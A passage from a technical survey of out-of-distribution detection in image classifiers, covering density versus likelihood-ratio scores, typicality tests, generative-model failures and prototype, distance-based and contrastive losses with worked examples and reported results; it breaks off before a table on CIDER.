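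Li and colleagues illustrate the difference between density and ratio with a one-dimensional example. ID inputs follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers follow N(2, 1). The detection score is the input's density under N(μ, 1), so the model matches the ID distribution when μ = 0.

This score falls with distance from μ. It ranks an ID input X above an outlier Y when |X − μ| < |Y − μ|, which is equivalent to

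(Y − X)(Y + X − 2μ) > 0

The two factors must have the same sign. Y − X and Y + X both have mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent because X and Y are independent normal variables with equal variance. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that Y − X is positive is Φ(√2) = 0.921. Writing A for the probability that Y + X exceeds 2μ, which is Φ(√2(1 − μ)), gives

AUROC = 0.921 × A + 0.079 × (1 − A)

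For the true model, μ = 0 and A is also 0.921, so the AUROC is 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, A approaches 1 and the AUROC rises to 0.921. Most of the gain occurs by μ = −1, where the AUROC is 0.919.

The ratio, here r(x) = exp(2x − 2), explains this. It increases with x, and a model centred far to the left ranks inputs in the same order. The true model gives −3 and 3 the same score, although r is about 0.0003 at −3 and 55 at 3.

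The wrong model does better only because its error is in the direction away from the outliers. If the outliers followed N(−2, 1), its AUROC would be 0.079. If half of them lay on each side of 0, r would rise with distance from 0 and the true density would be the optimal score. Its AUROC would still be 0.855, while that of the model on the far left would fall to 0.5. The example shows that a better fit can mean worse detection, but nobody could choose a wrong model that detects better without knowing something about where the outliers lie.

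*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) generalizes the argument. If p/q can be normalized to a density, using that density as the model gives the best possible AUROC for distinguishing p from q, even though it is usually a poor model of the ID data.

### The same conflict in trained networks

Li and colleagues also tested this on the activations of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They began with the Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis detector and gradually replaced their shared covariance Σ with the identity matrix I:

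Σ(t) = (1 − t)Σ + tI

As t increased, the likelihood of ID test data fell, but the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose at every step. Overfitting of the original covariance can't explain this result, because the likelihood was computed on test data.

A plausible explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance divides by variance. A shift of 0.3 in a direction with a variance of 0.01 adds 9 to the squared distance, but only 0.09 when the covariance is the identity. Shrinking gives less weight to directions in which training activations hardly vary, and on this network those directions apparently carried little information about unseen classes. The result covers one network and one outlier set, and it depends on the scale of the activations, since multiplying them all by ten would make the identity matrix smaller relative to their covariance.

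The relationship between likelihood and detection was less simple for normalising flows, which model a density by transforming the data through invertible layers into a simple distribution. Li and colleagues trained flows of different sizes on pictures of celebrities and used CIFAR-10 as outliers. Detection was poor in the flows with the lowest likelihoods, improved as likelihood rose, and then got worse.

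They also tested a Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet-1K to remove noise from pictures. They used its diffusion loss, the error in predicting the added noise, as the score. This score worked decently on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, where the model often reconstructed noisy images accurately although it had never trained on that dataset. The diffusion loss only approximates a bound on the likelihood, so this failure is weaker evidence about density itself than the covariance experiment.

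### Higher likelihood for foreign images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the total for house numbers was about 3,300 bits lower. A flow trained on pictures of clothing similarly assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits.

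Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images when trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging five flows didn't fix the problem, and stopping training early wouldn't have either. But a flow trained on house numbers didn't give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's variances are 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For a simplified class of flows, they used an approximation to show that the lower variances alone should raise the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers. Moving the pixels of any image closer to grey also raised its likelihood.

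A Gaussian example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ID inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers differ only in having variance 0.8. The squared length averages 3,072 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of 78, and 2,458 for outliers, with a standard deviation of 63. Nearly every outlier is therefore closer to the centre than nearly every ID input. The ID density is higher there, so even scoring inputs by the true ID density gives an AUROC close to 0.

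### Typicality, misestimation or architecture

The Gaussian also suggests a remedy. Its density is highest at the centre, yet almost all samples lie at a distance of about √3,072 = 55 from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that a detector should look for inputs with typical densities rather than high ones. Their test flags an input if

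|−log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p over the training images, and held-out ID images set the threshold ε. (The test can also average over a batch of inputs.) In the example above, the outliers' squared lengths are nearly eight standard deviations too small, so the test catches them easily. On real images, it detected several of the difficult outlier sets, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. It can't reliably detect outliers whose typical densities match those of the ID data.

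Typicality also depends on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that if a transformation makes the data uniform, every input has the same density and passes the test. Li and colleagues object that the choice of which quantity should be typical is arbitrary. Samples from the Gaussian have a length close to 55 and coordinates that average close to 0. An input with every coordinate equal to 1 has a typical length but a very atypical average, while the centre has a typical average but a length of 0.

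Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, a perfect model would detect them perfectly, and the high likelihoods must be estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 images makes their density positive everywhere. That is correct, but with very little noise the density at a house number could still be tiny, so the reply doesn't show that a perfect model would fail on this pair of datasets.

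*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) draws a more cautious conclusion. Its typicality-based test worked well in the earlier evaluation settings, which suggests that a failed likelihood test isn't clear proof of a badly fitted model. But Zhang and colleagues note that a test can also succeed by compensating for estimation errors, so detection results alone can't settle the dispute.

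If the models are wrong, architecture may explain why. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, 2020) found that flows learn general transformations that aren't specific to the training images, along with correlations between nearby pixels. It also found that changing the flows' layers could bias them towards the content of the images. This is good evidence that architecture contributes to the failure in flows. The details of flow layers can't explain the same failure in PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, though a shared tendency to model local pixel patterns could.

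### When density and ratios work

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can beat chance against every possible set of outliers, so any useful detector needs some assumption about the outliers. For example, a density detector has an AUROC of 0.5 when ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and outliers are the absolute values of draws from N(0, 1), because both have the same distribution of densities under the ID model.

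Likelihood ratios make that assumption explicit. They divide the ID density by a background density that stands in for the outliers, and the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The background model can be trained on perturbed training data, or it can be a general image compressor. The ratio is optimal if the background model matches the real outliers, but it may do worse than density alone otherwise.

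The relative Mahalanobis distance is one such ratio, because subtracting squared distances amounts to dividing Gaussian densities. Its background model is the Gaussian fitted to all the training activations, which was a poor model for the aeroplane at (2, 5) in the earlier example.

Another option is to model the density of a classifier's activations instead of pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 pixels and another on the activations of a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy, in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. The pixel model gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, as Glow had, while the activation model separated the two much better. Classifier activations leave out much of the pixel detail that misleads a density model, but they can also leave out what distinguishes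 an unseen class.

They then used ImageNet-1K as ID data with three vision transformers trained without labels. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, while DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. The table gives the average AUROC over four outlier datasets. The residual detector uses only the residual from ViM.

| Encoder | KNN | Residual | Diffusion density |
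|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 66.6% | 65.5% | 63.8% |
| DINO | 87.3% | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 93.2% |

For each encoder, the choice of detector changed the AUROC by less than three points. With the diffusion density, replacing MAE with DINO raised the AUROC by more than 23 points, even though both encoders have the same basic architecture and were trained on ImageNet-1K. This is strong evidence that the training method can matter much more than the density estimator. However, neither MAE nor DINO is an alternative loss for a classifier trained on labels. DINOv2 raised the AUROC further, but it was also trained on far more images, so that gain may come from the data.

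Järve and colleagues fitted a diffusion model to the activations of OpenOOD's cross-entropy ResNet-18 networks. The AUROC was 86.9% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 73.1% in the other direction. OpenOOD's near-OOD averages for MSP, which also include Tiny ImageNet, are 88.0% and 80.3%, so the diffusion model has no obvious advantage on these pairs. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose slightly, to 88.5%, when the likelihood formula's correction for stretching was dropped, leaving only the Gaussian density at the point where the diffusion model maps the activations.

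Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation can always make the outliers uniform, which would make density optimal. Even if they are right, finding that transformation would require knowing how the outliers are distributed.

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits diffusion densities to the representations of several encoders instead of relying on a single set of coordinates. The encoders differ in their sensitivity to covariate and semantic shifts, and the method judges each input by its most anomalous score. Using more scores raises the false alarm rate, so the method has to correct for their number. For example, if four independent tests each flag 5% of ID inputs, 18.5% of ID inputs will be flagged by at least one.

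## Prototype and distance-based losses

Distance detectors work best when each known class occupies a small, separate part of activation space, but standard cross-entropy doesn't train for that directly. Several groups have therefore designed losses that pull each class's activations close to a point called its prototype. They hope unknown inputs will then fall into the gaps between classes, where a distance score can flag them.

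Detecting unknown classes by their distance from prototypes requires more than tight clusters of training images. New images of the known classes must also land near their prototypes, or the detector will flag them too. The encoder must place unknown classes away from the prototypes. The score must also depend on the absolute distance to the prototypes, and the probabilities in the best-known prototype loss do not.

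### The linear classifier inside the prototype loss

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, replaced the last linear layer with learned prototypes m(1) to m(K) and assigned each input to the nearest one. Their method, generalised convolutional prototype learning (GCPL), adds two terms. Distance-based cross-entropy is −log p(y), where the probabilities come from squared distances:

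p(k) = exp(−τ‖z − m(k)‖²) / [sum over j of exp(−τ‖z − m(j)‖²)]

The constant τ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. The centre term is λ‖z − m(y)‖², the squared distance to the prototype of the correct class, with weight λ. (The method allows several prototypes per class, but on CIFAR-10 a single one was at least as accurate as two to five.)

These probabilities seem to measure closeness to a prototype. Expanding the square shows that they don't:

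−τ‖z − m(k)‖² = −τ‖z‖² + 2τ m(k)·z − τ‖m(k)‖²

When the logit −τ‖z − m(k)‖² is expanded, the term −τ‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is an ordinary linear layer with weights 2τm(k) and biases −τ‖m(k)‖². Distance-based cross-entropy is therefore standard cross-entropy with each class's bias determined by the length of its prototype. Yang and colleagues derived the linear decision boundary and concluded that this loss alone would not let a network reject unseen classes.

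Suppose two classes have prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and τ = 1. An input at (10, 0) has squared distances of 81 and 121, which differ by 40, so the probability of the nearer class is 1/(1 + e^−40), or almost exactly 1. An input at the prototype (1, 0) has squared distances of 0 and 4, so its probability is only 0.982. MSP therefore gives a higher in-distribution score to the input 9 units from the nearest prototype than to the one exactly on it, whereas a detector that uses the distance itself would reject the distant input.

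### What the centre term adds

In GCPL, only the centre term rewards compactness. Its gradient with respect to z is 2λ(z − m(y)), which pulls the activations towards the prototype in every direction, including those that don't affect the softmax output. In the example, distance-based cross-entropy keeps falling as a training picture's activations move right, past their prototype. With λ = 0.01 and the prototypes fixed, the total loss is lowest at about (1.5, 0), where the gradients of the two terms cancel.

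Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested how well they rejected CIFAR-10 photographs. When the threshold accepted about 99.2% of digits, an ordinary softmax network rejected 25% of the photographs. GCPL rejected 96% using its probabilities and 99.99% using distances.

The two GCPL figures come from the same network, so the difference between them shows a real benefit from scoring by distance. But scoring GCPL by probability already gave most of the improvement over softmax, so the loss had also changed where the network mapped the photographs in feature space. The test was easy because photographs look nothing like digits. It also put softmax at a disadvantage, because the network had only two activations for ten classes.

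### Distances that softmax doesn't cancel

The cancellation depends on squaring the distance. Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid it with IsoMax, a loss that uses the plain Euclidean distance. During training, the logit of class k is

ℓ(k) = −E‖z − m(k)‖

with E, the entropic scale, set to 10. All prototypes start at the zero vector, because random starting points made the results fluctuate. After training, Macêdo and colleagues remove the scale (E = 1), compute the softmax probabilities, and use their negative entropy as the detection score.

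If the distances to two prototypes are 0.5 and 1.5, the nearer class has a probability of 0.99995 with the scale and 0.73 without it. The network can thus reach a low training loss while its probabilities at test time stay close to uniform. Macêdo and colleagues explain the benefit by the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the least committed distribution that fits what is known. This explanation is incomplete, because high entropy for both known and unknown inputs wouldn't help a detector tell them apart.

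A likelier explanation is that removing the scale keeps the probabilities from saturating near 0 and 1. When the logits are nearly equal, the entropy is approximately log K minus half the variance of the logits across classes, so the score still depends on the distances to all K prototypes. In the paper's experiments, detection performance was no longer high when the scale was kept at test time.

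IsoMax's probabilities depend on the differences between an input's distances to the prototypes, so they don't measure how far away the input is. By the triangle inequality, an input's distances to two prototypes can differ by at most the distance between those prototypes. This limit prevents confidence from growing toward 1 as inputs move far away, as Hein and colleagues proved it does in ReLU networks, but confidence need not fall with distance. With prototypes at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), an input at (10, 0) has distances 9 and 11, and an input at (1, 0) has distances 0 and 2, so both get the same probability.

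van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, drop softmax altogether. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a score between 0 and 1, using a radial kernel that falls with distance from the prototype:

q(k) = exp(−‖W(k)z − m(k)‖² / (2nσ²))

The matrix W(k) projects the activations into an n-dimensional space for class k, and σ sets the width of the kernel. Each prototype is a running average of the projected activations of its class. The loss treats every class as a separate binary decision:

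L = −log q(y) − sum over k ≠ y of log(1 − q(k))

The scores q(k) are not divided by a sum over classes, so no shared factor cancels. The loss term −log q(y) equals ‖W(y)z − m(y)‖²/(2nσ²), which is a centre term, and the remaining terms push the activations away from the other prototypes. The detection score is the largest q(k), which approaches zero as the projected activations move away from all prototypes.

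The table compares these scores for the two prototypes above. It uses τ = 1 for GCPL, and for DUQ it leaves out the projection and sets nσ² = 1.

| Input | Distance to nearest prototype | GCPL probability | IsoMax probability | DUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | almost 1 | 0.88 | almost 0 |
| (1, 9) | 9 | 0.98 | 0.55 | almost 0 |

IsoMax lowers the classifier's confidence on an input that lies off to the side of the prototypes, but not on one that lies straight beyond them.

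### Fixed anchors

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, fix the prototypes before training and work with logits instead of activations. The anchor of class k has a value of 10 on that class's own axis and 0 on the others, so any two anchors are about 14.1 apart. If d(k) is the plain distance from an input's logits to the anchor of class k, the loss is

L = log [1 + sum over k ≠ y of exp(d(y) − d(k))] + λd(y)

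with λ = 0.1. The logarithm is cross-entropy applied to negative distances, as in IsoMax, and λd(y) is a centre term without the square. After training, Miller and colleagues move each anchor to the mean logits of the correctly classified training images.

They reject an input if its smallest value of d(k)(1 − s(k)) is too high, where s(k) is the softmax of the negative distances. This score combines distance with label uncertainty, which can outweigh distance. With two classes anchored at (10, 0) and (0, 10), an ambiguous picture with logits (7, 5) is 5.8 units from its nearest anchor and scores 0.34. An outlier with logits (50, 0) is 40 units away but scores only 0.0007 because one anchor is clearly nearer, so the detector would flag the ambiguous picture before the outlier.

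### Points for what a class is not

*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) raises a different problem, that learned prototypes may end up in the same region as unknown inputs. It builds on *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points* (2020), which introduced a point r(k) to represent everything outside class k. The reciprocal point for "cat", for example, represents non-cats, and the network chooses the class whose reciprocal point is farthest from the input.

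Chen and colleagues measure this with

δ(k) = ‖z − r(k)‖²/D − z·r(k)

where D is the number of activations, and apply softmax to γδ(k), with γ a constant. The term ‖z‖²/D is again the same for every class and cancels. The result is another linear classifier, with weights −γ(1 + 2/D)r(k). Chen and colleagues recognise that their classification loss alone leaves the space of unknown inputs unconstrained, so they add a penalty:

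max(‖z − r(y)‖²/D − R, 0)

A penalty keeps each class within a learned squared distance R (scaled by D) of its own reciprocal point. Classification pushes the known classes outwards while the penalty holds them in, so they gather around the edge of a bounded region and leave the middle for unknown inputs.

The design relies on unfamiliar images producing short activation vectors, which would put them in the middle of the feature space. Chen and colleagues show plots of a small digit classifier in which this largely holds for Japanese characters, house numbers and CIFAR-100 photographs. They report state-of-the-art results, but they found that images from a simple generator could fool the classifier, even when these looked quite unlike the known classes. They therefore extended the method to also train on generated images.

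### Triplets and separation terms

Triplet loss, which comes from face recognition, uses no prototypes. It compares an example a with a positive example p of the same class and a negative example n of another class. If D(u, v) is the squared distance between the activations of u and v, the loss in the version that Genç and colleagues use is

L = max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + α)

with a margin α of 1. The detection score is the distance to the nearest training example.

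The triplet loss is zero when the anchor a is closer to the positive p than to the negative n by at least the margin, so it doesn't require compact classes. If a lies at 0, p at 3 and n at 4 on a line, the squared distances from a are 9 and 16, and the loss is zero for any margin up to 7. Yet a and p, which share a class, are three times as far apart as p and n, which don't. The choice of triplets also affects training, because those that already satisfy the margin contribute nothing. A common choice is to use semi-hard negatives, which are farther from a than p is, but by less than the margin.

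*CASE* (Feng, Jin and Wang, 2024) combines a compactness term with a term that separates the prototypes. It scales activations and prototypes to length 1, an approach the next section covers. The compactness term is cross-entropy on squared distances, each divided by a number s between 0 and 1 that the network computes for the input. Despite its name, this term rewards an activation only for being closer to its own class's prototype than to the others, as in GCPL without the centre term. The network can also reduce the term by lowering s without moving the activations.

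Feng and colleagues say that the separation term maximises the distances between prototypes, but the printed formula averages exp(‖m(j) − m(k)‖²) over all pairs of classes, and minimising that would pull the prototypes together. The formula is presumably missing a minus sign.

### Results against cross-entropy

The table gives results from the papers that proposed each method. In the fourth column (scores) and the fifth (AUROCs), cross-entropy comes first and the new loss second.

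| Loss | Network and training classes | Outliers | Detection scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoMax (2019) | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | MSP / entropy | 74.7% / 92.0% |
| IsoMax (2019) | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | MSP / entropy | 71.3% / 85.3% |
| DUQ (2020) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Softmax output / largest q(k) | 90.6% / 92.7% |
| Class anchor clustering (2020) | Small convolutional network, 20 Tiny ImageNet classes | The other 180 classes | MSP / weighted distance | 57.7% / 76.0% |
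| CASE (2024) | ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | Average of nine datasets | ODIN / ODIN | 78.1% / 88.7% |

Macêdo and colleagues also tested the loss and the score separately. Against Tiny ImageNet, replacing MSP with entropy on the cross-entropy network raised the AUROC only from 74.7% to 76.3%. Keeping MSP but training with IsoMax raised it to 89.2%, which is good evidence that the loss itself helped in their set-up. Classification accuracy hardly changed (77.4% with cross-entropy, 77.3% with IsoMax). The results against images of house numbers are less encouraging, because AUROC rose by 14 points but FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 79.8%.

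The large gain for class anchor clustering probably overstates the effect of compactness. When Miller and colleagues trained with only the cross-entropy part of their loss, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was still 71.7%, far above the 57.7% they list for softmax. They give no standard deviation for the softmax result, so it may come from an earlier paper with a different training recipe. Adding the centre term raised the AUROC to 77.2% in this experiment. Centre loss, an older method that adds a similar term to ordinary cross-entropy, reached 76.5% with the same anchors and was within two points of class anchor clustering on all six datasets.

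They also measured how much known and unknown images overlapped in their distance to the nearest class centre, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for separate ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the coefficient was 0.98 with cross-entropy and 0.91 with their loss. Their loss made the known classes more compact, but most of the overlap remained.

CASE has the advantage of using the same score for both networks, but its cross-entropy baseline was weak. The ResNet-18 that Feng and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 misclassified 8.3% of test images, compared with 4.9% for CASE. The cross-entropy ResNet-18 of van Amersfoort and colleagues misclassified only 5.9%. Since AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, some of CASE's gain may come from better training in general.

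On CIFAR-100, the compactness term alone cut FPR95 from 77.2% to 52.6%, and adding the separation term cut it to 47.3%. With separation alone, the network misclassified 99% of images because that term involves only the prototypes and doesn't train the encoder.

Results conflict on whether fixed or learned prototypes work better. Feng and colleagues found that CASE, which learns its prototypes, did better than CESED, an earlier method with fixed, evenly spaced prototypes, but the two methods also use different losses. Miller and colleagues compared fixed and learned anchors more directly, although the learned version needed an extra cross-entropy term for stability. Fixed anchors did about one point better on the four datasets of objects and animals, and slightly worse on house numbers. The difference is small enough that either choice seems reasonable.

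### Compact classes don't keep unknown ones out

All these losses, except the version of reciprocal points that uses generated images, are trained only on images of known classes. A centre term falls to zero once all cat images have the same activations, and it does not constrain the activations of dog images. A dog image could therefore match the cat prototype exactly, and it would then get the same score as a perfect cat under every scoring method in this section.

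The pull towards a prototype could even make this more likely. It acts in every direction, so it trains the encoder to discard features that vary among cats, such as the shape of their ears. An unfamiliar animal that differs from cats mainly in its ears would then be harder to detect.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this problem feature collapse. Their toy example, like that of Winkens and colleagues, has a second feature that classification doesn't need. They note that a network can ignore such a feature even when it is trained with a distance loss. Whether it should depends on what the feature means. Ignoring a medical measurement would be a mistake, because an extreme value is a warning sign, but ignoring the surface temperature of a distant planet would be correct.

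Their results on CIFAR-10 against house numbers support the objection. DUQ had an AUROC of 86.1% when trained with the loss above, compared with 90.6% for ordinary cross-entropy. It reached the 92.7% in the table only with a gradient penalty on how the scores respond to the input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much that the loss encourages the network to map very different ones to the same prototype.

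The distance loss did much better with a three-layer network trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. DUQ had an AUROC of 94.8% without the penalty and 95.5% with it, while cross-entropy had 84.3%. Compactness therefore doesn't always harm detection, but the CIFAR-10 result shows that a distance loss can do worse than cross-entropy on a standard pair of datasets.

The gradient penalty is

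μ(‖∇ₓ [q(1) + … + q(K)]‖² − 1)²

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and μ is the weight of the penalty. It grows if the summed scores change too quickly as the picture changes, and also if they hardly change at all. On a toy dataset, a version that penalised only rapid change left the network confident far from the training data.

The penalty acts on a single gradient, so it does nothing to preserve sensitivity in directions orthogonal to that gradient. A CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values, has 3,071 independent directions of this kind. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is speculative and that collapse remains mathematically possible. The penalty also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2% and nearly quadrupled training time per epoch.

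DUQ has been difficult to scale up. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to produce a reasonable ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation and tuning carefully made training possible, but *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* was more stable and gave better final results. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites evidence that single-network methods of this kind are generally sensitive to architecture and training choices.

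Miller and colleagues found a similar limit with class anchor clustering. It reached an AUROC of 87.7% when trained on the four vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 and tested with ten animal classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers. A competing method reached 92.8% by also training the network to recognise random transformations and giving it a reconstruction of each image as extra input. Miller and colleagues suggest that four classes gave their network too little data to learn features that separate unknown classes from known ones.

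## Contrastive and prototype training on the unit sphere

Contrastive losses compare training images with one another instead of with prototypes. Some are lower when the encoder distinguishes two images of the same class, which encourages it to keep details that pulling images towards a prototype would discard.

### The supervised contrastive loss

Training starts by making two randomly altered copies, called views, of each picture in a batch, for example by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. The encoder computes each view's activations z, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps z to a shorter vector, usually with 128 entries. Dividing that vector by its length gives a point u on the unit sphere, where the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them.

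For one view i, the loss from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) is

L(i) = −(1/n) × sum over p of log [exp(u(i)·u(p)/τ) / D(i)]

D(i) = sum over a of exp(u(i)·u(a)/τ)

Here p runs over the n other views in the batch of the same class as i, and a runs over all other views, whatever their class. The numerator pulls views of one class together, and D(i) pushes views of different classes apart. Because every u has length 1, the network can't lower the loss by making its vectors longer, as it can with cross-entropy.

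The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to angles. Suppose a view of a cat has a cosine of 0.8 with another cat and 0.3 with a dog, and the batch contains nothing else. With τ = 0.1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.993 and the loss is 0.007. With τ = 0.5, the fraction is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A low temperature also concentrates the repulsion on the most similar views. A dog with a cosine of 0.7 repels the cat 148 times as strongly as one with a cosine of 0.2 when τ = 0.1, but only 2.7 times as strongly when τ = 0.5.

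After training, detectors usually drop the projection head and measure distances between the activations z.

### What comparing individual images preserves

Winkens and colleagues used a contrastive loss without class labels. It pulls together two views of the same picture and pushes all other pictures away, including those of the same class. To separate two cats, the encoder has to keep features that distinguish them, such as posture or ear shape, and these features may also help distinguish a cat from an unfamiliar animal.

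This argument doesn't apply to the supervised version, which pulls the embeddings of the two cats together until they coincide. Both versions also train the encoder to ignore whatever the augmentations change, including colour.

Winkens and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 three times the usual width for 1,000 epochs with the contrastive loss alone, then for 100 or 200 more with cross-entropy added. They fitted a Gaussian to each class and scored each input by its highest density under any of them. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 1, so that increasing the logits without limit no longer reduces the loss. The table gives the AUROC with and without each addition.

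| Training | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
| With contrastive training | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

Label smoothing, a one-line change to cross-entropy, helped about as much as contrastive training did. When label smoothing was already in use, contrastive training added 4.2, 2.1 and 0.3 points. All four networks used the same architecture, augmentations and score, but the paper doesn't report the batch size or training length of the networks without contrastive training, so longer training could explain part of the gain. The plain Gaussian score was also a weak baseline on CIFAR-100. The same paper lists an AUROC of 77.1% for MSP on that pair, only about a point below the full method.

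Repeated runs give better evidence that contrastive training changes what the encoder keeps. Winkens and colleagues ranked each CIFAR-100 outlier against the CIFAR-10 test images and compared the rankings across five random starts. An outlier's percentile varied between runs with an average standard deviation of 20.7 points under cross-entropy alone, and 10.6 points when contrastive training and label smoothing were added. They suggest that an ordinary classifier learns features useful for detection only by chance. However, label smoothing alone reduced the variation to 12.8 points, so contrastive training doesn't explain the whole reduction. The full method also needed the wide network, since the 78.3% fell to 74.2% at normal width. Even with the wide network, it accepted many buses and pickup trucks as cars or trucks.

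*SSD* (2021) applies the Mahalanobis distance to a network trained with a contrastive loss, and its variant SSD+ uses the supervised version of that loss. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested SSD+ on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers, textures and three scene datasets (Places365, LSUN and iSUN) as outliers. Under the Mahalanobis distance, the average FPR95 was 37.9% for cross-entropy and 14.6% for SSD+. Combining cross-entropy with the label-free contrastive loss gave a worse FPR95 (40.5%) but a better AUROC than cross-entropy alone (91.0% compared with 86.5%).

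That result counts against the idea that contrastive training helps mainly by preserving differences within classes, because the loss that removes those differences did far better. The network may have been too small for the label-free loss. But the supervised loss must work for some reason other than preserving those differences, possibly the arrangement of the classes on the sphere.

### How far apart classes can be

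If m(1) to m(K) are class prototypes of length 1 and c is the average cosine between pairs of them, then

0 ≤ ‖m(1) + … + m(K)‖² = K + K(K − 1)c

so c can't be lower than −1/(K − 1), the value that the class means reach under neural collapse. With ten classes the limit is 96.4°, and with a hundred it is 90.6°. Adding classes therefore brings the limit close to a right angle and then hardly changes it, provided there are enough dimensions. A sphere in 128 dimensions has room for 129 equally spaced prototypes. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, some pairs have to be closer together.

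The argument for spreading classes apart assumes that outliers land between prototypes, as a fox might land between cats and dogs. An outlier halfway between two prototypes is separated from each by half the angle between them. If the prototypes are 60° apart, the outlier is 30° from each, which may be no farther than many of the classes' own images. If they are 96.4° apart, it is 48.2° from each.

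### CIDER

CIDER, the method that Ming and colleagues propose, optimises the angles directly. It models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart on the sphere of a round Gaussian:

p(u) = C(κ) exp(κ m(k)·u)

The number κ sets how tightly the class gathers around its prototype, and C(κ) makes the total probability one. When κ = 0, the points spread evenly over the sphere. If all classes are equally common and share the same κ, Bayes' rule gives the class probabilities as a softmax over m(k)·u/τ, with τ = 1/κ. Training then works as follows:

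1. Make two views of each picture and compute u for each.
2. Move the prototype of the picture's class towards u, by replacing m(k) with αm(k) + (1 − α)u and scaling the result back to length 1. The constant α is 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.
3. Compute the compactness loss, which is −log of the softmax probability of the correct class.
4. Compute the dispersion loss, which grows as prototypes get closer together: (1/K) × sum over i of log [1/(K − 1) × sum over j ≠ i of exp(m(i)·m(j)/τ)].
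5. Update the network to reduce the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss.

At test time, the score is the cosine similarity to the k-th nearest training image, with k = 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for CIFAR-100.

The compactness loss already spreads the classes somewhat. Suppose two prototypes are 60° apart. An image exactly on its own prototype has cosines of 1 and 0.5 with the two prototypes. An image 60° from its own prototype, on the side away from the other, has cosines of 0.5 and −0.5, so the gap is larger and the loss is lower. As images move outwards, their prototype follows, because it is their moving average. If the prototypes were opposite each other, the loss would be lowest for an image on its own prototype.

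The next table gives average angles that Ming and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, and FPR95 under the Mahalanobis distance. The outlier column shows how much farther outliers lay from their nearest prototype than in-distribution images did.

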